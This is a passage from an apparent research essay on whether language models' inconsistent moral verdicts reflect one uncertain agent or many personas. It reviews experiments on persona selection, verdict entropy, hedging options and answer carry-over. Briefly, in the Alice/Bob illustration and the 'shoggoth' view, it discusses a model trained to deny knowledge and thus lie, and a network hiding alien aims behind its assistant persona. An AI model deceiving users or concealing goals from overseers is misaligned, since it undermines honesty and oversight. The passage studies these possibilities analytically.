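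On their view, the network leaves pretraining with a range of hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training supplies evidence. Each training example pairs an input $x$ with a response $y$, and hypotheses that predicted the response gain weight at the expense of those that did not. For two hypotheses $h_1$ and $h_2$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid x, y)}{P(h_2 \mid x, y)} = \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)} \times \frac{P(y \mid x, h_1)}{P(y \mid x, h_2)}.$$

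Suppose the hypothesis that the Assistant is careful and honest starts with a probability of 1%, and each training example is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true. After ten independent examples, the odds in its favour are about 10 to 1, and after twenty they are more than 10,000 to 1. Developers use far more than twenty examples, so post-training could quickly remove most of the speakers learned in pretraining.

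### Signs of a single character

Some of the best evidence for this view is that a model's traits change together. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example stating that the United States has 38 states. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German, without showing it any German replies. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it replied in German. Both results are easier to explain if training changes the network's representation of who is speaking than if it only teaches separate habits.

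These results don't show how many speakers there are, though. Training on bird names could have changed one character's outlook or given more weight to nineteenth-century speakers already in the crowd. Marks and colleagues themselves explain such results as shifts of weight between hypotheses.

They also wrote a message from a user that offered two tasks and left the choice to a coin toss. Heads meant a simple probability exercise with dice, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks and with the sides swapped, it gave a much higher probability to the outcome it would prefer, while the pretrained model behind it typically gave each side about 50%. The coin was supposed to be fair and the message was the user's,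 so the Assistant's preferences were affecting text that the Assistant was not speaking.

This suggests that post-training gives a model one set of preferences that isn't limited to a single role. But the tasks in these experiments were among the model's most and least preferred. Any helpful assistant would rather calculate dice odds than poison a city, so a crowd of them would share that preference. A better test for the running example would use two outcomes between which the model's own verdicts split 70–30.

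The kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues provides a different kind of evidence. If a model holds a crowd of speakers and narrows it as a conversation goes on, then showing it many choices by one person should shift the weight towards speakers like that person. The researchers used data from 132 people, each of whom made 40 choices between two patients. They gave eight models 20 of a person's choices and asked them to predict the other 20. Seeing these examples changed the models' accuracy by between −5.6 and +5.8 percentage points compared with seeing none, and no model got above 64.2% (guessing would give 50%). A simple decision tree fitted to the same 20 choices reached 76.6%, and a small neural network reached 82.4%.

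So the examples contained plenty of information about each person's values, and the models hardly used it. That fits a single character whose views are hard to change better than it fits a flexible group of characters. But the prompt cast the model as an assistant representing a user. Inferring how someone weighs age against drinking from 20 cases is also partly a statistical exercise, and the models may have been bad at it.

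### The character's uncertainty, or uncertainty about the character

The formal statement in *The persona selection model* is that post-training produces a probability distribution over Assistant personas, and that both chance and context affect which persona a particular run simulates. The model "does not assert the Assistant is a single, coherent persona".

The 70–30 split could therefore still come from a crowd. Two versions of the Assistant could be equally polite, good at programming and honest, and disagree only about the act in our dilemma. Both would predict every training example equally well, so no example would change the odds between them. If the approving version had 70% of the weight before training, it would still have 70% after a million examples. Training removes speakers who differ on what the examples cover, but it can leave other disagreements unchanged.

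A novelist who hasn't decided whether a heroine would forgive her unfaithful husband might have her forgive him in one draft and throw him out in the next, sure of herself both times. The novelist could instead write a heroine who can't decide whether to forgive him. The one-agent account requires this second kind of heroine. The persona selection model is equally compatible with both kinds, since the novelist could also create a new, decided heroine for each draft.

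A network can also play a character badly. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it reasoned that this was correct, answered that it was not, and then corrected itself. Their best guess is that the network combined two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, one who says no to easy yes-or-no arithmetic questions and one who is knowledgeable. They compare it to an actor given contradictory stage directions. A moral verdict could vary between samples for a similar reason, with no dissenting speaker and no moral doubt.

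Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant explains, and they describe several possibilities. On what they call the shoggoth view, after a monster from horror fiction, the network is an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask. There would then be one agent, but its values might have little to do with the Assistant's verdicts. On the operating-system view, the network has no aims of its own and runs the Assistant as a computer runs a program, so any doubts belong to the Assistant.

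On an intermediate view, post-training adds a simple router that chooses which persona the model plays. In one illustration, a persona called Alice knows about events up to 2025 and another called Bob knows about events up to 2020. Developers train the model to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play an Alice who lies. It could also play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, so that neither persona lies. A router could likewise choose a strict persona for medical dilemmas and a lenient one for family quarrels. Users would see what looked like one Assistant with inconsistent principles, but the many-speakers account would be true of it.

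Marks and colleagues don't think existing observations decide between these views. In their experience, the persona selection model remained just as useful for predicting what assistants do even though developers greatly expanded post-training during 2025, but this is an informal impression. Most of the experiments they cite came before the 2026 statement of the model, so the model explains known results more than it successfully predicts new ones.

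### Wavering where the case is close

If one agent is undecided about some dilemmas, its verdicts should vary on those and stay fixed on the others. Small changes in presentation should also change its verdict mainly on the dilemmas it is undecided about. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva looked for both patterns in their study of Reddit dilemmas. They put all 2,939 original dilemmas to four models three times each, which gave 35,268 verdicts. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. To measure entropy, the researchers drew their 15 samples on 200 of the dilemmas. They divided the entropy by $\log 5$, so that 0 means unanimous verdicts and 1 means an even spread over all five options. On this scale, a 70–30 split between two verdicts scores 0.38.

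| Model | Mean entropy | Dilemmas with three identical verdicts | Verdicts that changed when the story had a new point of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.043 | 96.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.055 | 93.8% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.093 | 90.2% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.157 | 86.6% | 27.0% |

GPT-4.1 would have this average if its answers split 70–30 on about 11% of the dilemmas and it gave the same answer every time on the rest. For DeepSeek V3, the share of split dilemmas would be about 41%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.4 also hides some wavering, since it turns a 70–30 split in a one-token answer into about 89–11.

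To see whether this spread predicts instability, van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured entropy on runs 2 to 15 and counted how often an altered version of the dilemma received a different verdict from run 1. The two were correlated in every model, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3 in the results section, though the abstract gives a range of 0.37 to 0.71. In a fitted statistical model, an altered dilemma had a 15 to 25% chance of a new verdict if its entropy was about 0.05, and 35 to 55% if it was 0.4.

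Part of this link would exist even if the alterations had no effect. A two-way split with an entropy of 0.4 is about 66–34, and two independent draws from such a split differ 45% of the time. This is in the middle of the predicted range, so ordinary variation between runs could account for most of the changes on the contested dilemmas. At an entropy of 0.05, two draws would differ only about 3% of the time, so most of the changes on the settled dilemmas must come from the alterations. Measuring entropy on separate runs prevents the same verdict from counting on both sides of the comparison, but it doesn't remove the effect of variation between runs. A cleaner test would sample each altered dilemma many times and compare the distribution of verdicts before and after the alteration.

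In one of their examples, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea even though caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. The researchers then replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, and three of the four blamed him. Overall, verdicts that blamed nobody changed in 54.0% of the altered versions, and verdicts that blamed only the other party changed in 8.9%.

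Suppose an undecided agent weighs the reasons for and against an act, and the balance comes out at $m$ plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. The agent answers "permissible" when the total is above zero, which happens 70% of the time if $m$ is 0.52 and 99% of the time if $m$ is 2.33. If a change of wording lowers the balance by 0.6, the 70% falls to 47%, which reverses the majority, while the 99% falls only to 96%.

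A crowd with varied thresholds would behave the same way, as it does when the stakes change. If the thresholds follow the same bell curve, the new wording changes the verdicts of 23 in 100 speakers in the close case and 3 in the clear one. The link between spread and fragility therefore shows that some dilemmas are close for the model, but not whether a single agent finds them close or a crowd divides evenly over them.

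Written reasoning gives a little more evidence, because it can show signs of doubt within one sample. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 9,831 reasoning texts from three models that reason in writing before they answer. They used another model to identify texts that revisited their conclusions, for instance by testing them against the facts or considering another interpretation. About 46% did. The same dilemmas tended to prompt reconsideration in different models, and the verdicts on those dilemmas were also less stable. When a dilemma prompted reconsideration under all three formats of the request, the verdicts agreed across formats 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it prompted none under any format.

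A confident speaker would have less reason to reconsider a verdict, so this favours doubt within a sample over disagreement between samples. The evidence is weak, though, because a model may have learned "but wait" as a stock phrase in careful-looking text. QwQ-32B reconsidered more than the other models, in 63% of its texts, and was also the least stable of the reasoning models. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that its reasoning was repetitive, adding length without reaching consistent conclusions.

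### An option for someone who is unsure

Two well-known cases in moral philosophy involve an option that makes sense only to someone in doubt. Philosophers usually tell Donald Regan's (1980) case as a story about ten miners trapped together in one of two shafts. Floodwater is coming, and a rescuer can block either shaft but doesn't know which one holds the miners. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one drowns them all, and blocking neither saves nine. In Frank Jackson's (1991) case, a doctor can treat a patient's skin complaint with one of three drugs. One will partly relieve it. Of the other two, one is a complete cure and the other is fatal, but the doctor can't tell which is which.

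Blocking neither shaft and giving the partial remedy are the sensible choices, even though the rescuer and the doctor each know that some other option would turn out better. Someone who was sure of the facts would never make either choice.

The uncertainty in these cases is about facts, but the structure carries over to uncertainty about morality. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, use a framework in which each moral theory $t$ gives each action $a$ a number $t(a)$, called its choiceworthiness, and $c(t)$ is the credence in the theory. One way to combine the theories is to choose the action with the highest expected choiceworthiness,

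$$EC(a) = \sum_t c(t)\,t(a).$$

Szabo and Modgil mostly treat the credences as the share of a population that supports each theory, but note that they could also express one individual's confidence in each. The formula is the same in both cases, but the order of events differs. In a crowd of confident speakers, each one chooses and we then count the choices, whereas an agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness combines the theories before it chooses.

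Suppose the credences are 0.7 and 0.3, and there are three options.

| Option | Score under theory 1 (credence 0.7) | Score under theory 2 (credence 0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −40 | −5 |
| B | −40 | 10 | −25 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 8 |

For A, the calculation is $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (-40) = -5$. A confident believer in theory 1 chooses A, and a confident believer in theory 2 chooses B. The agent that maximises expected value chooses C, which neither believer would pick. It should choose C whenever its credence in theory 1, $p$, is between 0.04 and 0.96. A has an expected value of $50p - 40$, which beats C's 8 only when $p$ is above 0.96, and by symmetry B beats C only when $p$ is below 0.04.

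If we give a model this kind of choice in fresh samples and it nearly always picks C, its answers can't be coming from a crowd of speakers who are each sure of theory 1 or theory 2. We couldn't rule out such a crowd using a dilemma with only two answers.

### Who else would choose C, and who would not

The test also has limits, because a crowd may hedge and an uncertain agent may not. The table compares how several kinds of respondent answer when they can choose only A or B and when they can also choose C.

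| Who answers | A or B only | A, B or C |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd: 70% sure of theory 1, 30% sure of theory 2 | 70% A, 30% B | 70% A, 30% B |
| One agent that maximises expected value | 100% A | 100% C |
| One agent that follows its favourite theory | 100% A | 100% A |
| One agent that follows each theory as often as its credence in it | 70% A, 30% B | 70% A, 30% B |
| Crowd: 70% are 90% sure of theory 1, 30% are 90% sure of theory 2, and all maximise expected value | 70% A, 30% B | 100% C |

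An agent that follows its favourite theory never picks C, however unsure it is, and neither does an agent that answers in proportion to its credence. So a model that avoids C may have no doubts, or it may have a response rule that keeps them from affecting the choice.

The crowd in the last row is the hardest case for the hedging test. Its members are all fairly sure but disagree, so they split 70–30 between A and B. Yet a 10% chance of a −40 outcome is enough to make them all choose C. This crowd explains both results, whereas the agent that maximises expected value would never produce the 70–30 split. Choosing C is therefore evidence that whoever is answering is unsure, but not that the same agent is answering every time.

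A single uncertain agent can still produce the 70–30 split between A and B if its choices are noisy. Suppose it chooses each option with a probability proportional to $e^{EC/\tau}$, where a larger $\tau$ means more noise. A $\tau$ of 23.6 gives that split, and if C is available, the agent picks it about 55% of the time. But equally noisy believers in one theory would pick C about 45% of the time, because it is only two points worse than their favourite. Larger stakes make it easier to tell the agent from the believers. If the bad outcomes score −200 and C scores −20, the same agent picks C 80% of the time and a believer picks it 22% of the time.

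The calculation also assumes that a point on one theory's scale is worth as much as a point on the other's. If we multiply all of theory 2's scores by a factor $k$, C remains the best option for any $k$ between about 0.1 and 56. With a factor of 100, the agent would choose B, and theory 2 would determine the choice despite a credence of only 0.3. Szabo and Modgil call such outcomes fanatical. They also point out that theories can differ greatly in how much they think is at stake. An absolute ban on torture, for example, may count torture as an order of magnitude worse than a theory based on consequences does. C would still be the best option with a factor of ten, but not if the ban had infinite weight.

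Some theories may only rank the options, not score them. One method for handling this gives an option two points when a theory ranks it first, one when it ranks it second and none when it ranks it last, then weights each theory's points by credence. A gets 1.4, C gets 1 and B gets 0.6. An uncertain agent that used this method would choose A and look like a confident believer in theory 1.

Real dilemmas don't come with scores, so a researcher has to find a compromise that no common moral view ranks first. This is difficult because some people confidently believe in compromise. If they make up 20% of the crowd, C gets 20% of the answers even though nobody is in doubt. Varying how good C is would help identify them. An agent with a credence of 0.7 should switch from C to A when C's score drops below −5, and one with a credence of 0.9 should switch when it drops below 5. Someone who believes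 in compromise as a principle has no reason to switch at either point.

Adding a third option, C, can also change how the agent judges A and B. Szabo and Modgil describe a self-driving car in a tunnel that must either hit three pedestrians or swerve, which would probably kill its passenger. People may judge that it should swerve. If the car can also scrape along the wall, at the risk of injuring the passenger and seriously injuring one pedestrian, sacrificing the passenger begins to look like heroism beyond duty. Szabo and Modgil argue that this should lower the credence in the theory that demanded the swerve. So a credence inferred from a choice between two options may no longer hold when a third is added.

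### Coin flips, abstentions and requests for information

Dickerson and colleagues tested whether models would avoid a moral choice if they could. They reran their forced-choice experiment on the same pairs of patients, with "Flip a coin" as a third option and each model's earlier answers still in the conversation. People who had answered the same kind of question with the same option chose to flip a coin fairly often, and at similar rates across the pairs. The models chose it significantly less often, and only in a few cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but still much less often than people.

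The researchers then tried other wordings for the third option: that both patients deserve the kidney, that neither does, that they are too similar, or that the model needs more information. The wording somewhat affected Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision remained rare. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

This counts against the idea that these models are agents who notice their doubts and express them when they can. It doesn't count strongly against uncertainty itself, because flipping a coin isn't a hedge of the kind C represents. In the numerical example, a coin flip between A and B is worth −15 under each theory, the average of 10 and −40. Choosing A is worth −5, so an uncertain agent that maximised expected value would never flip the coin. A confident speaker might flip it, on the principle that two patients with equal claims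 should have equal chances.

Some of the coin flips seem to reflect a principle more than doubt. When the researchers asked about each pair in a new conversation, Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped a coin on two pairs in which the patients differed only in how much they drank. DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 each did so on one such pair. This consistency suggests a fixed rule that the difference shouldn't matter. At a temperature of 2, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o almost always chose the coin, but they often wrote gibberish, and the researchers resampled until they got a clear answer.

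The models may also have had little uncertainty to express. They were nearly unanimous on most pairs even when they had to choose. The exceptions tended to involve competing considerations. DeepSeek-R1, for example, gave the kidney to a 32-year-old with two dependents in 35% of runs and to an 18-year-old with none in 65%. A sharper test would offer an alternative to choosing a patient and check whether the model took it more often on those pairs than on others.

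Asking for more information is closer to what an uncertain agent should want. If it could learn which theory is correct before choosing between A and B, it would always get 10 instead of an expected −5, so the answer would be worth 15 points. With C available, it would be worth only 2. A confident believer would gain nothing from it. But the option to ask for more information in the kidney study most naturally refers to facts about the patients, and a speaker with firm moral views can want those too. A better version would offer an argument about which theory is correct, or advice from someone who had studied both.

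Models withhold judgment more often when nobody asks them for a verdict. On the unaltered Reddit dilemmas, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found no verdict in 0.2% of replies when the request asked for an explanation before the label, and in 2.0% when the usual instructions were in the system prompt, which sets up the conversation. When they sent only the dilemma, the share rose to 21.0%. The models then mostly offered support and practical advice, and 9.2% of replies blamed the narrator, compared with 38.2% when the request asked for a verdict first. A forced choice may therefore hide some reluctance to judge. But another model classified these free replies, and in a sample that people also classified, it found no verdict in 40% of replies, while the people found none in 15 to 19%. Reluctance to blame a user could also come from politeness rather than moral doubt.

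Training can make models choose indecision more often without making them choose it in the same cases as people. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 human kidney choices, some of which were coin flips. None of the models had expressed indecision before the training, but afterwards all of them did in a substantial share of their answers. More than 60% of their coin flips were on choices where the person had not flipped a coin, and they missed more than 75% of the choices where the person had.

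## Whether answers to related dilemmas move together, and why

Asking a model two related dilemmas in the same context can show which answers occur together, which repeated answers to a single dilemma cannot. Suppose one dilemma is whether a son may help his dying mother end her life, the other is whether a nurse may do the same for a dying patient, and the model answers "permissible" to each in 70% of fresh samples. A sample's answer sheet is the list of answers it gives to a set of dilemmas in the same context.

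### Two tables with the same totals

If the model makes a separate random draw for each answer, both answers are "permissible" with probability $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$. If every sample instead comes from a speaker with one firm view of assisted dying, the two answers always agree.

| Source of the answers | Both permissible | Only the first | Only the second | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
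| Speakers with one firm view on both | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

In both rows, each dilemma taken alone still gets 70% "permissible". *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) gives a starker example with two yes-or-no questions that each split people evenly. In one population each person gives the same answer to both questions, and in the other each person gives opposite answers. Each question's totals are the same in both populations, but no answer sheet appears in both.

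It takes few samples to tell the rows of the table apart. Independent draws would give one "permissible" and one "wrong" on 42% of sheets, so the chance of seeing no such sheet among twenty is about 2 in 100,000. With these totals, the correlation between the answers is

$$r = \frac{P(\text{both permissible}) - 0.49}{0.21},$$

which is 0 for independent draws and 1 for the firm speakers. A correlation clearly above zero rules out an agent that makes a new, unconnected draw for every answer. Other kinds of agent remain possible.

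### Other causes of a correlation

An agent might have a credence of 0.7 in a theory that permits both acts and 0.3 in one that forbids both. It could pick one theory at random at the start and use it for both answers. If it picks each theory with a probability equal to its credence, 70% of its answer sheets will approve of both acts and 30% will condemn both, the same as with the firm speakers. So a response rule now has to specify when the agent makes its random draw, as well as the odds.

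The agent could also answer the first dilemma at random and then give the same answer to the second to avoid contradicting itself. This would again produce the same table, even though the agent used no theory to choose its answers. This is an extreme case of carry-over, the effect of an answer already in the context on later answers.

Carry-over can also be partial. Suppose the second answer copies the first half the time and is otherwise a fresh draw with the usual 70% chance of "permissible". After a first "permissible", the chance of another is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.85$. After a first "wrong", the chance of "permissible" is $0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.35$. The four pairs then have probabilities of 0.595, 0.105, 0.105 and 0.195, and the correlation is 0.5.

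A crowd of completely sure speakers can also match these figures if half of them each hold the same view of both acts, as in the firm-speaker row, and the other half have unrelated opinions about sons and nurses, in the proportions of the independent row. The average of the two rows is the half-copying table.

| Source of the answers | Both permissible | Only the first | Only the second | Both wrong |
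|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent that picks a theory and keeps to it | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| One agent that answers at random, then stays consistent | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| One agent whose second answer copies the first half the time | 0.595 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.195 |
| Sure speakers, half of them with unrelated views | 0.595 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.195 |

Such a match is always possible. The probability of any pair of answers is

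$$P(a_1, a_2) = P(a_1)\,P(a_2 \mid a_1),$$

which describes an agent whose first answer influences its second. We can also always divide a crowd of sure speakers into four groups in the proportions of the table. Two answers per sheet therefore fit both accounts, whatever the researcher finds, unless we limit how carry-over works or which speakers exist. (Longer sheets allow stricter tests, such as a search for a few latent classes of speaker.)

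Varying the order of the options can also create a correlation between answers to two dilemmas on the same sheet. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asked models which of two acts was morally worse and presented every pair in both orders to offset the effect of list order. This is a sensible precaution, but pooling the results can mislead when each sheet has two dilemmas. Suppose a model answers "permissible" to each dilemma 90% of the time when that option comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second, and the answers are otherwise unrelated. If the researcher pools equal numbers of sheets in each order, the share with two "permissible" answers is $(0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53$, and the correlation is 0.19, even though it is zero within each order. Calculating the correlation separately for each order avoids this problem.

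### When the answers do not move together

A correlation of zero is consistent with the many-speakers account, which predicts a correlation only where speakers' views on the two dilemmas are correlated. Suppose the second dilemma is whether to report a friend who cheated in an exam. A person's view of assisted dying may not predict their view of reporting the friend. If 49% of a crowd approve of both acts, 21% approve of only the first, 21% approve of only the second and 9% approve of neither, the crowd produces the independent table, even though every member is sure of both answers. To learn anything from a zero, a researcher first needs some idea of how people answer the same pair of dilemmas.

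A correlation of zero can also result from two effects that cancel out. *Think Before You Lie* (2026), a study of honesty in moral dilemmas, cites research from 1968 that found people often judge a bad deed less severely after a worse one. The study presented each scenario alone, so it did not test whether models do the same. Suppose half of the speakers approve of each act 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. If the first answer doesn't affect the second, the second is "permissible" on 76% of sheets where the first was, and on 57% of the others. If each verdict made the opposite verdict a little more likely next time, both figures could move to 70%, and the correlation would be zero even though the speakers still differed.

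### Heckman's two kinds of persistence

Economists have studied a similar problem in employment records. In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, Heckman (1981) asks why people who have experienced something, such as employment, are more likely to experience it again. One possible reason is that the experience changes them or their opportunities, so that an "otherwise identical individual" without it would behave differently later. Heckman calls this true state dependence. The other possible reason is that people differ in lasting, unmeasured ways, so their past predicts their future without affecting it. Heckman calls this spurious state dependence.

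Heckman illustrates the difference with urns of red and black balls, where drawing a red ball means that the person works in that period. Past draws can help predict later ones in two ways. Each person may have a different urn whose contents never change, so past draws reveal what is in it. Or everyone may start with the same urn but add more red balls after each red draw, so past draws change the contents. A firm speaker is like an urn with balls of only one colour, and carry-over is like adding balls. Heckman also describes an urn in which some of the balls are replaced at random after every draw, whatever colour was drawn. Recent draws then predict the next one better than distant draws do, as might happen if a model's line of thought drifted over a long answer sheet.

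To separate the two causes, Heckman recommends following the same people for a long time and giving each of them their own baseline. A simple version is

$$d(i,t) = \phi(i) + \delta \sum_{t' < t} d(i,t') + U(i,t),$$

where $d(i,t)$ is 1 if woman $i$ works in period $t$ and 0 if she does not, $\phi(i)$ is her baseline, $\delta$ is the effect of each earlier period of work, and $U$ is chance. An analyst who gives everyone the same baseline will mistake lasting differences for effects of past work. Heckman found that past work still predicted employment among married women past their childbearing years after allowing for such differences, but that poorer controls greatly exaggerated its effect.

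Even with people, this approach depends on assumptions. Torgovitsky (2019), in *Nonparametric Inference on State Dependence in Unemployment*, shows that employment records alone can never rule out either that past employment has no effect or that it explains all of the persistence in unemployment. Assuming stability over time as well, the paper estimates that this effect, called state dependence, accounts for at least 30 to 40% of the four-month persistence of unemployment among American men with a high-school education.

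### Why the remedy fails for a language model

Heckman's remedy works because people keep their differing views regardless of which answers are recorded for them. Suppose a crowd has firm views on assisted dying, with 70% in favour. Those who answer "wrong" to the first dilemma never answer "permissible" to the second. But if a researcher fills in "wrong" as everyone's first answer, 70% of the crowd will still answer "permissible" to the second. The difference between 0% and 70% shows that the first answer did not cause the second.

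A researcher can just as easily insert an answer into a model's turn in a conversation, but for a model with no hidden reasoning this reveals nothing new. Such a model writes its verdict straight away, and its probabilities for the next token depend only on its fixed weights and the text so far. An inserted "wrong" and a sampled "wrong" are the same tokens. If the rest of the context $c$ is also the same, then

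$$P(a_2 \mid c, \text{sampled "wrong"}) = P(a_2 \mid c, \text{inserted "wrong"}).$$

If the two answers always agree when the model writes both itself, the second will also always be "wrong" when the researcher inserts "wrong" as the first. This experiment separates the two causes in people, but with a model it only reproduces the table the researcher already had.

By Heckman's definition, all of this model's correlation would count as true state dependence. This doesn't count against the many-speakers account on its narrowing reading, because an inserted answer changes the speakers' weights exactly as a sampled one does. A network that uses the first answer to infer who is speaking looks the same from the outside as an agent that wants to be consistent.

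Individual baselines don't help either. Fresh samples from one prompt all begin with the same text, so they have the same $\phi$ until their first answers differ, and by then the difference is part of their history. Asking the second question thousands of times after the same first answer, which would be impossible with a person who remembers, gives a more precise estimate of $P(a_2 \mid a_1)$ but doesn't reveal its cause.

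Inserting an answer can be informative if the model reasons in writing and the reasoning stays in the context. A sampled "wrong", unlike an inserted one, then comes with the reasoning that led to it. If second answers agree more often with sampled first answers than with inserted ones, something in that reasoning must link the first and second answers. It could be a theory that one agent settled on or the outlook of a particular speaker.

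### How much one answer changes the next

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured carry-over in 22 open models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. Armstrong wrote six yes-or-no questions about each of 120 entities, including chess, tomatoes, penguins and politicians. Two of the chess questions were "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" Pairing the questions about each entity in both orders made 3,600 pairs. For each pair, Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer and compared the resulting probabilities for its second answer. None of the models used hidden reasoning.

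The measure is the coupling,

$$\kappa = \log \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{yes first})}{P(\text{no} \mid \text{yes first})} - \log \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{no first})}{P(\text{no} \mid \text{no first})}.$$

If the coupling is positive, the second answer is more likely to be "yes" when the first is "yes" than when it is "no", and if it is negative, less likely. If we treat "permissible" as "yes", the coupling is 0 for independent answers and $\log(0.85/0.15) - \log(0.35/0.65) = 2.35$ in the half-copying example. The coupling is also the logarithm of the table's odds ratio, which is the product of the two matching cells divided by the product of the two mixed ones.

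Changing the first answer changed the probability of a "yes" to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model. (In the half-copying example, the change is 50 points.) A "yes" to the first question often made a "yes" to the second less likely. In 15 of the 19 models trained to follow instructions, fewer than half of the pairs had a positive coupling. Some negative coupling is reasonable, since someone who calls a tomato a fruit has less reason to call it a vegetable. But in one version of Qwen3-4B, the share of pairs with a positive coupling rose from 12% to 81% when the prompt described the model as a helpful assistant instead of a randomly selected adult taking a survey. Researchers therefore have no standard amount of carry-over to subtract from a correlation.

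Armstrong also looked for the effect inside the networks. A network represents the text so far as long lists of numbers, and the difference between these lists after "Yes" and after "No" defines a direction. Armstrong averaged the directions for many questions and removed the resulting direction across a range of layers. At most 17% of the coupling remained in any model, even for entities not used to calculate the direction. In the instruction-trained models, removing a random direction left at least 75%.

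This suggests that much of the carry-over comes from a general record of having answered yes or no. If a network used each answer to infer what kind of person was speaking, we might expect a "yes" about whether politicians are honest to leave a different trace from a "yes" about whether popcorn is healthy. The main prompt invited the model to act as a random member of the public, so the setting favoured distinct speakers.

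The evidence is still far from conclusive. People differ in how readily they say yes, so a general signal could itself describe a speaker. The signal's effect also depended on the second question, so one shared direction could produce a varied pattern of answers. Removing the direction also affected more than carry-over. Even with a refined method that largely preserved the models' general abilities, Qwen3-1.7B changed its answer to 40% of questions asked on their own.

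Armstrong's questions were not moral dilemmas either. The closest were about whether most members of a profession are honest or trustworthy. Most of the questions were also far from a 70–30 split. In about two-thirds of the pairs, the instruction-trained models would have given their second answer with at least 99% probability if asked only the second question. Removing the direction worked equally well when that probability was below 90%, leaving 6% of the coupling on average, so the result may extend to closer calls, though nobody has yet shown that it extends to moral questions.

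### Designs that could still help

A researcher could tell the model that someone else called the son's act wrong, and then ask about the nurse. If this changes the second answer as much as the model's own "wrong" does, a verdict in the context, whoever gave it, is enough to explain the correlation.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did something similar with factual questions in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked the same question again, sometimes with advice from an invented second model. Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer, and 32.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx". When they told it that the first answer came from another model, it switched 33.2% of the time with the answer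 visible and 31.3% with it hidden, not a significant difference. In another experiment, the researchers replaced its answers to very easy questions with wrong ones, and it corrected them 74.5% of the time, so it was not blindly copying its own answers.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model is driven to be consistent with itself. If moral verdicts behave the same way, we could rule out mere exposure to a verdict as the cause of a correlation, but we could not rule out narrowing. Narrowing also predicts a larger effect from the model's own answers, because they are much stronger evidence about which speaker it is playing than somebody else's answers are.

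The "xx" version keeps the first dilemma in the context but hides its verdict, so the researcher can also see how far reading about the son changes the model's judgement of the nurse. The 70% from separate conversations may not be the right baseline for a second question on a sheet.

A researcher can also reverse the wording of the second dilemma and ask whether it would be wrong for the nurse to act. Someone who approves of both acts should say "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. If a first "yes" makes a second "yes" more likely, the model is repeating its earlier answer rather than applying a consistent moral view. Armstrong's finding makes this check especially important.

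Researchers could also choose pairs of questions on which people's opinions correlate for social reasons, with no obvious principle connecting them. A crowd of simulated people should reproduce these correlations. An agent that only tries to avoid contradicting itself has no reason to reproduce them, though an agent undecided between whole outlooks might. A clear correlation would therefore be evidence against an agent that is only consistent, but it would not prove that there are many speakers.

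The closest substitute for Heckman's remedy is to give each speaker a history separate from their answers. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, had models answer surveys as the narrators of life stories, as Kang did. Compared with other ways of describing a persona, the stories improved the match to human answer distributions by up to 18% and measures of consistency by up to 27%. But Moon and colleagues asked their questions one after another, so some of the consistency may have come from earlier answers influencing later ones.

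To separate the effect of a shared story from the effect of the model reading its own first answer, a researcher could ask each dilemma in its own context after the same story, and then ask both in one context. Suppose half of the stories lead to "permissible" 90% of the time on each dilemma, and the other half 50% of the time. Two answers given in separate contexts after the same story would then both be "permissible" 53% of the time, 4 points more than the 49% expected if the answers were independent. If the figure rises to 59.5% when both dilemmas are in one context, the excess is 10.5 points. The stories explain 4 of those points, and the other 6.5 appear only when the model can read its first answer. However, this method works only for speakers with a story, and most users who ask for moral advice don't supply one.

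### How survey simulators link their answers

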